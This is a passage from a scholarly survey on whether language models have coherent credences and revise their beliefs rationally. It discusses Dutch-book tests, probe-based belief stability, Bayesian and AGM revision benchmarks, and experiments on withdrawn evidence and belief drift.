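If beliefs belong to the characters a model plays, anyone could explain away a contradiction by saying that a new character had begun to speak, and no model would ever count as incoherent. To prevent this, researchers need a way to identify characters that doesn't depend on whether their statements agree.

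Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 characters and found that a few directions in the activations accounted for most of the differences between the characters. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70 per cent. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a lasting character occupies a stable region along such directions. They think the evidence is strongest for the usual assistant, and also find some for the malicious character that emerges from training on harmful examples. They regard Darwin as a shallow role that the assistant plays, which would explain why playing him hardly affects the truth readings.

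They also ran a small experiment on how a character persists. In a long conversation, Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They kept the text the same but shifted the activations stored from the model's earlier replies towards those of the usual assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always gave the ghost answer, while the altered one always called itself a language model. So the character depended on the stored activations as well as the text.

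This continuity also gives a reason to attribute beliefs to the conversation instead. A character who appears halfway through can use everything the model has stored since the beginning, including conclusions the model reached as the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. He kept his memories, and most people would say he was the same person with a new personality. By the same reasoning, an assistant that turns into a healer would be one believer whose opinions had changed, and we could ask whether it had good reason to change them.

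Hofweber and colleagues tie coherence norms to training for truth, so their argument may apply more strongly to the assistant than to other characters a model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training brings out and refines the assistant, one of the many characters a model can simulate. If they are right, developers have trained mainly the assistant's states to be true. False claims the model makes while playing a healer might then be no more irrational than a novelist's, but the assistant could still be at fault for contradicting itself.

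The choice also affects how researchers should test for coherence. Many experiments ask about a claim in one conversation and its negation in another, so that one answer can't influence the other. A mismatch then counts against the trained model, or against an assistant that is the same believer in both conversations, but not against either conversation alone. To test a single conversation, researchers have to ask both questions in it, and the second answer may then agree with the first only because the first is already in the model's context.

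## Whether a model's degrees of belief fit together

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Oslo is in Norway and 0.5 that it isn't. If it treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 0.70 for a bet that returns 1.00 if Oslo is in Norway, and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1.00 if it isn't. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the model spends 1.20, gets back 1.00, and loses 0.20 either way. If the two credences added up to less than 1, someone could guarantee a profit by buying both bets from the model. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

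A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey used the idea in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti later proved that credences allow a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this theorem to score language models, with a larger guaranteed loss meaning a less coherent set of answers. Researchers can calculate the loss without knowing whether any of the events happened.

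The argument doesn't depend on real losses, so it applies even though a model has no money to lose. The two bets together are worth exactly 1.00 to anyone who notices that one of them must win, but the model has priced them at 1.20, so it has put two values on the same thing. Like Joyce's argument from accuracy, this gives a reason for credences to be coherent, but it assumes that the numbers are the model's credences and would guide its choices.

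### Probabilities that models state

The simplest way to test a model's credences is to ask for them as numbers, instead of deriving them from "yes" and "no" as the Minimal Assent Connection does. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They combined the answers into sums that ought to equal zero. For example, the days that are rainy or cold are the rainy days plus the cold days without rain, so

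cr(rainy) + cr(cold and not rainy) − cr(rainy or cold) = 0

The models' totals for sums like this one tended to be above zero. They were close to zero when a sum had equal numbers of plus and minus signs, and they grew as the excess of plus signs grew. People's answers show the same pattern. Larger models came closer to zero than smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists developed for people. A person imagines a few cases, counts how many fit, and moves the result towards the middle because the sample is small. Suppose this adjustment turns an underlying credence *c* into 0.8*c* + 0.1. Coherent credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in the three events above would become answers of 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, and the total would be 0.10 instead of zero. On this explanation, the underlying credences are coherent, but the adjustment distorts the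 answers. Checking that the answers for a claim and its negation add up to 1 would miss the distortion, because 0.8*c* + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − *c*) + 0.1 always do. A model could therefore pass every such test and still give incoherent answers about combinations of claims.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built Dutch books from forecasting questions about politics, business and technology. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B ten scenarios for each of three rules:

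- Credences in an event and its negation should add up to 1.
- An event that can happen only if another does should not get the higher credence.
- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same credence.

Gemini broke all three rules when each question came in a separate conversation:

| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 0.50 | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 0.55 |
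| Will Russia control at least 70 per cent of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 0.60 | Will it control at least 75 per cent? | 0.80 |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 0.03 | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 0.10 |

A bookmaker could sell Gemini both bets on the presidential election for 1.05 and pay back 1.00. When the questions for a scenario came in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50 per cent. When they came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma.

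The high violation rates overstate how incoherent the models are. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation equally, however small, because a bookmaker can make any guaranteed loss larger by raising the stakes. For the rule about Donbass, they asked about six thresholds, and a single pair out of order counted as a violation. A few scenarios are also faulty because they treat courts "blocking" a restriction on postal voting as the same event as courts "striking it down", when a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 0.70 for blocking and 0.60 for striking down were therefore coherent. Still, some violations were too large to dismiss. Gemini gave a probability of 0.35 to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 0.88 to there being none, which adds up to 1.23 instead of 1.

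*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that answers that fit no single set of probabilities indicate a fault even if they come from separate conversations, because either the underlying beliefs break the rules of probability or the method of measuring has distorted them. That is right if the trained model is what holds the beliefs. If each conversation has its own believer, Gemini's answers about Taiwan are only a disagreement between two believers. But the two have the same weights and received almost the same prompt. If they have the same evidence and still differ by 23 points, at least one has probably responded to it badly.

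Coherence is easier within one conversation, because a model that has just written 0.50 for a Democrat can subtract that from 1. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no single, lasting representation that they draw on in every conversation.

### Newer models and hidden causes

Some newer models are much more coherent across separate conversations, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source. In separate calls, he asked how likely a claim was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful or careless. The answers should satisfy this rule:

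cr(claim) = cr(careful) × cr(claim | careful) + cr(careless) × cr(claim | careless)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the source being careful and 0.4 to its being careless, and gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Together, these imply a probability of 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74 for the claim. If the model gives 0.80 when asked directly, the gap is 6 percentage points. The average gap was 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

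Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings. A gap that disappears when the answers are averaged across wordings is noise, but one that remains suggests that the model's judgements conflict. The models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly came from changes in wording, while many of Gemini's remained after averaging. This partly answers Keeling and Street's worry that no single wording reveals a model's credence, since researchers can measure how much the wording matters and subtract that effect.

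On the simplest questions, which needed only a calculation from stated probabilities, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent on average, as anything that calculates correctly would be. They tended to be less coherent when the records used words such as "usually" and the models had to supply their own numbers. They were also less coherent about claims made up of several linked parts, and for some models this was true even when the records stated every probability. Across all the questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the correct probabilities as they were from fitting one another, so getting each answer right cannot fully explain its coherence. It seems to have interpreted the same words in much the same way each time.

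### Probabilities and decisions

A Dutch book works only if the probabilities a model states are the ones it would act on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models act on their stated probabilities, using medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. A model stated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

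Nobody knows how much weight a model gives to a missed diagnosis, so Yamin and colleagues looked for requirements that hold whatever that weight is. One is that the stated probability should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3, then diagnoses 40 of them and rules out the condition in the other 60. If the 40 turn out to be ill more often than the 60, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, most of them by a modest amount. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama.

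The other requirement is that a model's choices shift towards diagnosis as its stated probability rises. The choices clearly met this requirement in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama on fever. The evidence was too weak to tell in the remaining six.

A model could fail the test about left-out information even if the same credence guided both its answers. For example, it might round credences of 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3 when stating them, while its decisions still reflect the difference. Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's credence from several answers and found that the decisions of highly capable models contained very little information beyond that estimate. Some of the failures may therefore result from relying on one stated number.

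*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models choosing which contracts to attempt made approximately rational decisions, given the chances of success they had stated. But when Yamin and colleagues ran a test much like Potash's on their medical cases, they found large inconsistencies among the probabilities models stated, even in models whose decisions fitted those probabilities well.

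### Graded belief stability

The tests so far use only what models write. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead looked for coherence in the activations of 12 instruction-tuned models. The models had 3 to 72 billion weights and were released in 2024 and early 2025.

Some researchers started from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief should remain probable when we assume any other claim the believer does not reject. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile than its belief about Paris, because the model has not ruled out a claim that contradicts it.

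To find a model's beliefs, Dies and colleagues trained a probe on sentences labelled "true", "false" or "neither". The "neither" sentences used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." For each new sentence, the probe gives the three labels probabilities that add up to 1. They count the sentence as a belief if "true" gets the highest probability, as a disbelief if "false" does, and as a suspended judgement if "neither" does. For each subject, they set the threshold for belief at the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs, which was between 0.36 and 0.56.

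The graded stability of a belief *P* is the share of the model's other beliefs and suspended judgements *x* for which the credence in *P* given *x* stays above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the model has a credence of 0.9 that Oslo is in Norway and 100 other beliefs and suspended judgements. If supposing each of these in turn leaves the credence above 0.5 in 88 cases, the belief's stability is 88/100 = 0.88. Another belief with a credence of 0.9 might stay above 0.5 in only 60 cases and have a stability of 0.60. Both beliefs are unstable under Leitgeb's original definition, which requires the credence to stay above the threshold for every *x*.

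Dies and colleagues read the model's credence in *P* given *x* by running the model on a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and applying another probe with the same three labels. They trained this probe on 6,750 such sentences, giving each the same label as *P* unless *x* was false, in which case they labelled it "neither". They used the probe's probability of "true" as the conditional credence.

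This differs from the conditional credence in the Bayesian rule, which can be higher than the credence in *P* alone when *x* is good evidence for *P*. Under the labelling rule, "Given *x*, *P*" is true only when *P* is, so a coherent reading for the whole sentence can never be higher than the reading for *P* alone. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their number is not a standard conditional probability. They also tried a method closer to the standard definition, which ranked beliefs similarly but put most stability scores near 1.

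For a typical model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for the definitions of words. Most of the suppositions were unrelated to the belief. The location of Surat, in India, is no evidence about the location of Oslo, for example. A model that responded only to reasons would therefore keep nearly all its beliefs under nearly all these suppositions. Schouten and colleagues found that unrelated text disturbs the reading, so a low score may reflect that disturbance more than a conflict between beliefs. To measure the fragility in the Oslo example, researchers would need many more suppositions like "Oslo is in Sweden".

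### How close the readings come to coherence

Dies and colleagues also tested whether the readings for *P*, *x* and "Given *x*, *P*" could all come from one set of probabilities. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and subject. The standard is extremely strict. For example, the readings break a rule if the probe gives "Oslo is in Norway" a 0.03 probability of being false, but gives the same claim a 0.04 probability of being false after "Given that Surat is in India".

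They therefore measured how far the nine numbers, three for each sentence, would have to move to become coherent. The median distance was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. A distance of 0.05 would mean changing all nine numbers by 5 percentage points, or only four of them by 7.5 points.

These small distances don't show that a model's whole set of beliefs is nearly coherent, because the test checks only two claims at a time. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each voted for one of two candidates, and someone is certain that Ann and Ben voted differently, that Ben and Cara did, and that Ann and Cara did. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. This person's beliefs are badly incoherent, yet they would pass a test that checks two claims at a time.

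Readings can also easily be nearly coherent when they are close to 0 or 1. If a probe gives almost 1 to *P*, to *x* and to "Given *x*, *P*", the numbers fit together almost automatically. For this reason, Potash left out questions whose correct answers were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Dies and colleagues had no such filter, so the small distance for cities may partly reflect how easy sentences about cities are to classify.

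### How much the training labels contribute

Dies and colleagues labelled single sentences by the facts and "given" sentences by a logical rule. These labels are perfectly coherent, so a probe that reproduced them exactly would have a distance of zero whatever the model believed.

Labels can't explain the whole result, because Dies and colleagues tested the probes on cities, drugs and words that had not appeared in training. The activations must therefore have carried information about which sentences were true. But they might have recorded the truth of each sentence separately, while the probe for "given" sentences learned from its labels how to connect them. The distances also depended on the type of probe. One type gave distances similar to the main results, while a simpler type, based on average activations, gave larger ones.

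A better control would be to train a probe only on single sentences and then apply it to "given" sentences without training it on those. If its readings still fitted together, the logical rule used for labelling could not be the reason. Researchers could also train a probe on a different rule, for example one that labels the whole sentence "false" when *x* is false. If the probe learned this rule just as well, the original readings would be weak evidence of how the model itself treats a supposition.

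A behavioural experiment gives some independent support, because the labels contained no information about the behaviour it measured. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stabilities. They asked each model whether the claim was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they recorded how far the probability of the original answer had moved from its previous value. If it went from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.85 and then to 0.70, the average movement would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.10.

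The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between 1 and 3 percentage points. Only 11 of the 36 combinations had 95 per cent confidence intervals entirely above zero, and one had an interval entirely below it. The results are also not independent, since every model was tested on claims from the same collections. The same claims tended to be unusually fragile across models. That could be because the claims conflict with other things the models have learned, or because some subjects are obscure enough to disturb both the probe and the model.

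The challenges contained no evidence against the claims, so resisting them was usually right. But Dies and colleagues point out that stability isn't always good, because a false belief that no evidence could change would be very stable.

### How coherent a believer has to be

People break the rules of probability too. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Most philosophers take this as a failure to meet a norm, not as a sign that the norm doesn't apply. So being a few percentage points away from coherence doesn't rule out a model's having credences. But we can't conclude that models are as coherent as people, because Zhu and Griffiths compared the pattern of errors on much simpler questions than Potash's, and the models they used are now old.

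An average can also hide serious conflicts. DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers fitted together almost exactly on most of Potash's questions, but on a few they were consistently far apart. Someone who wanted to call the model irrational would point to those few, just as we criticise a person for a particular contradiction even if her other beliefs agree.

Near-coherence also does not show that coherence norms apply to a model. A weather program may calculate probabilities for rain and no rain that always add up to 1. If a bug makes them add up to 1.1, the program is faulty, but nobody would call it irrational. Dies and colleagues found that pre-trained models were almost as close to coherence as instruction-tuned ones. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that coherence norms do not apply to pre-trained models, these models come close to coherence without being subject to its norms.

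Worsnip ties incoherence to a disposition to revise, so a researcher could look at what a model does when it notices a conflict. In the single-conversation tests, the models avoided conflicts as they went along, so they had little to revise. The researcher could instead collect Gemini's 0.50 and 0.55 for the presidential election in separate conversations, show it both answers in a new one, and ask for its current view without mentioning that they conflict. As a control, the researcher could show it 0.50 for a Democrat winning and 0.55 for a man winning, which are coherent. A model with the disposition Worsnip describes would change the conflicting pair and leave the coherent pair alone.

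## Whether models revise beliefs correctly when evidence is added or withdrawn

Showing a model two conflicting answers tests whether it will resolve the conflict. But people more often change their minds because they gain or lose evidence, as when a newspaper retracts a report. Hofweber and colleagues deny that norms of revision apply to current models, but researchers can still compare models' behavior with what those norms would require. Researchers use two standards for this comparison, one for degrees of belief and one for full beliefs.

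### Two standards of revision

Bayes' theorem is the standard for degrees of belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a claim are the same as a credence of 1/5, or 0.2. The theorem then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a doctor gives odds of 1 to 4, a credence of 0.2, that bacteria caused a patient's sore throat. A test then returns a result that is six times as likely if bacteria are the cause as if they are not. She should multiply her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, a credence of 0.6. If the result were equally likely either way, it would be irrelevant, and her credence should stay at 0.2.

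The usual standard for revising full beliefs is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), its guiding idea is that people should change their beliefs as little as possible to accommodate new information.

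Imagine that Ida believes her sister's train arrives at six and that her own bicycle is in the shed. Her sister writes that she is bringing a suitcase, and later that the train arrives at eight. The theory's main requirements are:

- **Success:** Ida believes each new message.
- **Consistency:** her beliefs do not contradict one another, so after the second message she no longer believes that the train arrives at six.
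- **Inclusion:** she adds nothing except the new information and what follows from it together with her old beliefs. The suitcase gives her no licence to conclude that her sister is moving in.
- **Preservation:** when new information is compatible with everything she believes, as the suitcase is, she keeps all her old beliefs.

The second message conflicts with her old beliefs, so she has to give something up. She should obviously still believe that her bicycle is in the shed, although the original requirements do not strictly guarantee this. Researchers who test models often use "preservation" more broadly, to mean that unrelated beliefs should not change.

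The AGM theory leaves out two things that matter for responding to reasons. It assumes that new information deserves complete trust, whereas a Bayesian would ask how likely Ida's sister is to have misread the timetable. It also doesn't record which beliefs are based on which others. If Ida plans dinner for seven o'clock because the train arrives at six, the theory lists both beliefs without marking one as the reason for the other. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, a program he described in 1979, kept such records so that it could identify conclusions that had lost their support.

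### Updates in the right direction but of the wrong size

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues tested whether pre-trained models update their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires. In one of their texts, a speaker discussing literature is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". In separate runs, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each name without the evidence, to each name with the evidence, and to the evidence after each name. They used the last of these to calculate the update that Bayes' theorem required, then compared it with the update the model made.

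They did this for 6,460 combinations and scored each model by the correlation between the required and actual updates, both measured as changes in log odds. A GPT-2 model with 140 million weights scored 0.48, and a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion scored 0.74. Across all models, the correlation between the score and the log of model size was 0.906.

A model can score high and still change its credences too little, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. Every model moved less than it should have. The larger Qwen model moved in the right direction 76 per cent of the time, but its updates averaged about 0.48 times the required size. An update of that size would multiply the doctor's odds by about 2.4 instead of 6 and leave her with a credence of 0.37 instead of 0.6.

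In a poster on the study, Imran and colleagues say that the results are hard to reconcile with the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which merely repeat likely sequences of words. The results are evidence against the version of this view in which models store each sentence separately, because the models had to connect Austen with social observers in both directions. But the models were pre-trained, so the pattern may only reflect how well they predict what people write.

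Fine-tuned models can revise their probabilities too much as well as too little. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven of these models the results of 100 coin flips, one at a time, and recorded the probability each gave to heads on the next flip. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which is 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. The models usually changed their probabilities in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones, with up to 70 billion weights, often went too far towards 0 or 1.

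Written reasoning and the ability to run code remove much of this error. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated exact probabilities when a formula existed, and they stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. With code, they also closely approximated the answers when no formula existed. One set of problems used invented protein classes and laboratory tests, so the models could not have remembered the answers.

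This shows whether models can apply the rule, but not whether they revise their own beliefs, just as a student can solve an exercise about coloured balls without changing her mind about anything. To study the model's own state, researchers have to measure it directly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes one way to do this. It applies Imran and colleagues' score both to the probabilities the model states and to those a linear probe reads from its activations.

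### Accepting new information and damaging other beliefs

The 2026 benchmark *AGM-Bench* tests models against the AGM rules for belief revision. In its 2,400 artificial reasoning problems, a model receives new information that may contradict what it was told before. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, as the success and consistency rules require. But they systematically violated the inclusion and preservation rules by changing more than the new information made necessary.

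The problems became worse with successive revisions. Models went on using information that had been retracted and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. In Ida's case, the first error would be to keep planning for a train at six, and the second would be to start doubting where her bicycle was. A model that makes both errors is failing to track which beliefs depend on which information, rather than simply revising too little or too much.

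After theorists found that the original AGM requirements allow some unreasonable sequences of revisions, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four more requirements in 1997 to address this. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) gives this history. *AGM-Bench* includes the added requirements. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Both models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models.

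*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on Belief-R, a new dataset in which later premises can undermine an earlier conclusion. For example, someone might infer that a student will be in the library tonight because she has an essay to finish, then learn that she works there only when it is open. Models that were good at revising their conclusions often did worse when no revision was needed.

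### Taking away the support for an answer

Taking away a reason that a belief rests on should matter, but the belief should survive if it has other support. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) says that earlier tests of removing premises had not covered this possibility. A model could have passed them by changing its answer whenever something was withdrawn.

The simplest task gives three candidates scores. The rule is to choose whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Suppose B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, now because of B's score. If the scores were instead 9 for A and 7 for B, the answer should change to A.

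By withdrawing the statement that B has priority, the user asks the model to stop relying on it, not to conclude that B lacks priority. AGM theorists call this kind of belief change contraction.

Park and colleagues adapted three more tasks from existing datasets:

- **Locations:** Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the user withdraws the first report, she is still in the garden. If the user withdraws the second, she is in the kitchen.
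- **Conclusions from premises:** the model says whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. "Milo is an animal" follows from "Every cat is an animal" and "Milo is a cat", and becomes unknown without the second premise.
- **Conclusions from facts and rules:** a statement may have several independent sources of support. "Anne is quiet" might follow from her being blue and also from her being kind, given rules that blue people and kind people are quiet.

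The test covered ten models with publicly available weights, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each model first answered with all the evidence. After evidence was withdrawn, it answered once immediately and once after writing a brief reason. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
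|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Locations | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Premises | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Facts and rules | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The candidates task gives the clearest evidence about revision because every model could do it before having to revise an answer. When B still had the highest score after a withdrawal, the models abandoned the correct answer more than half the time. They scored 93.1 per cent on the cases where the answer should change, but that score alone doesn't show that they revised correctly, because moving away from B after every withdrawal would produce many of the same answers.

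The premises task shows this more clearly, because "unknown" is the correct answer in every case where the answer should change and in none where it should stay the same. A model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100 per cent on the cases that should change and zero on the others, an average of 50 per cent. The ten models averaged 56 per cent when they answered immediately. They were also more accurate on the cases that should change than they had been before the withdrawal, which is what answering "unknown" automatically would produce.

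In some of these cases, the user withdraws a statement that has nothing to do with the conclusion, such as "Anna is a teacher" when the conclusion is that Milo is an animal. If the model then doubts that Milo is an animal, that is a clearer failure to respond to reasons than overlooking a second argument would be. On the facts-and-rules task, however, many errors may be errors of logic, since the models got barely half the questions right even before any statement was withdrawn.

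The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. On the candidates task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17 per cent of the cases where it should have stayed the same, while Qwen3-32B did so in 98 per cent. Qwen3-14B also reached 98 per cent when it wrote a reason first. But on the harder premises task, even Qwen3-32B reached only 63 per cent with reasoning. The results vary too much by model and task to support a general conclusion about whether models can handle withdrawn support.

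### Why models give up answers that still have support

The models' written reasons show two common mistakes. In one candidates problem, S had a score of 837 and X had 774. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma 3 12B and 27B stated the rule correctly but chose X as having "the highest score at 774". They treated S as if the user had removed it entirely. In a facts-and-rules problem, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement "cannot be derived" but answered "false" instead of "unknown", treating a lack of support for the statement as evidence against it.

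The models may also have been responding sensibly to the conversation, since someone who withdraws a statement and immediately repeats the question often expects a different answer. An experimenter could rule this out by telling the model not to assume that. Park and colleagues tried something close to this with five of the models. One of their instructions was to use only evidence that had not been withdrawn and not to change the answer just because something had been withdrawn.

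Instructions of this kind raised accuracy on the candidates that should stay by 9.4 percentage points, but general advice to be careful raised it by 7.0. Across all four tasks, the most helpful type of instruction, which told models to judge from the remaining evidence, raised accuracy on the cases that should stay by only 3.2 points. Few of the errors therefore seem to come from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

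Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to look at the original evidence again or could rely on what they had kept from their first assessment. When no evidence was withdrawn, the models answered that they needed to look again in at most 4 per cent of cases on average. The figure rose after a withdrawal for all three wordings of the question. On every task except the candidates task, this response was less common when the model's assessment should stay the same than when it should change.

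That difference could mean that the models had already detected, to some extent, that the withdrawn statement was irrelevant. But they often abandoned the answer anyway, so their reports about needing the evidence poorly predicted how well they would use it. The reports also don't show what information the models used, because the original evidence stayed in the conversation throughout.

To examine that, the researchers intervened on the models' attention heads to prevent the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer, from drawing on the original evidence, the model's earlier answer, or both. This table shows the effect in percentage points on cases where the answer should stay the same, averaged over nine of the models.

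| Task | Earlier answer blocked | Evidence blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | +0.9 | −12.3 | −8.2 |
| Locations | −9.0 | −7.4 | −39.3 |
| Premises | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Facts and rules | −4.3 | −1.9 | −2.5 |

In the candidates task, the evidence seems to matter more than the earlier answer, as expected if the models were comparing the scores again. In the locations task, the models could largely make up for losing either source, but they did much worse after losing both. A model that had said "garden" could get the right answer by repeating itself or by rereading the reports, and we cannot tell from the intervention which it normally did.

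Models may still have used the premises on the premises task, despite the near-zero effects there. The researchers blocked only the last token, and the tokens of the withdrawal message and the repeated question could already have carried the information it needed. The averages also combine opposite effects. On the candidates task, blocking the earlier answer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22 points and lowered Gemma 3 4B's by 18. Park and colleagues add that the comparison runs used different software and separately generated first answers, so the numbers are only a rough guide to cause and effect.

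Training helped much more than instructions. The researchers fine-tuned five models on correct answers to each task, and accuracy on new cases where the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 32 to 53 percentage points, depending on the task. Qwen3-14B went from 17 to nearly 100 per cent on the candidates task. But training on that task alone added only 6 points on the premises, 6 on the locations and 2 on the facts and rules. The models seem mostly to have learned how to handle each kind of problem, whereas a person who understood that an answer can still hold after losing one of its reasons would apply this to every task.

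A correct answer doesn't show which reason the model is now relying on. If it keeps choosing B, it might have switched from relying on B's priority to relying on B's score, or it might have just repeated its earlier answer. To test this, a third message could correct B's score from 9 to 6. A model that had switched to the score should now choose A. In a control conversation, the user would make the same correction while B still had priority, and the answer should not change.

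### Beliefs that change when no evidence arrives

A belief can also fail to follow the evidence by changing when there is no new evidence. Bayesians rule this out with the martingale property, which requires a person's current credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her credence is 0.6 and a coming test has a two-thirds chance of raising it to 0.8 and a one-third chance of lowering it to 0.2. The average is 0.6, so she has no reason to change her credence before the test. If she expected the test to raise her credence on average, she should already be more confident.

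*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation. The model sees its earlier answers, but they contain no new information about the question. The average probability of each option across many runs should therefore stay the same, although the probabilities may change within a single run. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. In 2024, Falck and colleagues had found violations of this property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

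Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by including in the prompt a few answers the model had given in separate conversations. They reduced it further by fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. They suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot reach immediately.

The accuracy figures make it hard to accept that the original model's settled state is its real belief. On commonsense questions, the option favoured in long runs of answers was correct only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered once. If the settled state were its real belief, the model would know less about the questions than its first answers suggest. The request for a list of answers more likely disturbed the model. The prompt showed the format with a sample list of mixed letters, and a model might imitate that variety without becoming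 less sure of its answers. With five earlier answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78 per cent.

The martingale property can also be used to detect stubbornness. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's starting credence predicts the direction in which that credence will change. If high starting credences tend to rise during reasoning and low ones tend to fall, whatever the evidence, the model is entrenching its first opinion. Someone with good evidence may well become more confident, but she should not be able to predict beforehand that her confidence will rise.

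A model's beliefs might sometimes drift without its answers ever showing it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A model that started with a cat could switch to a dog after truthfully saying that its object was an animal and a common pet. Its answers would still be consistent, so researchers would have to track its internal state to notice the change.

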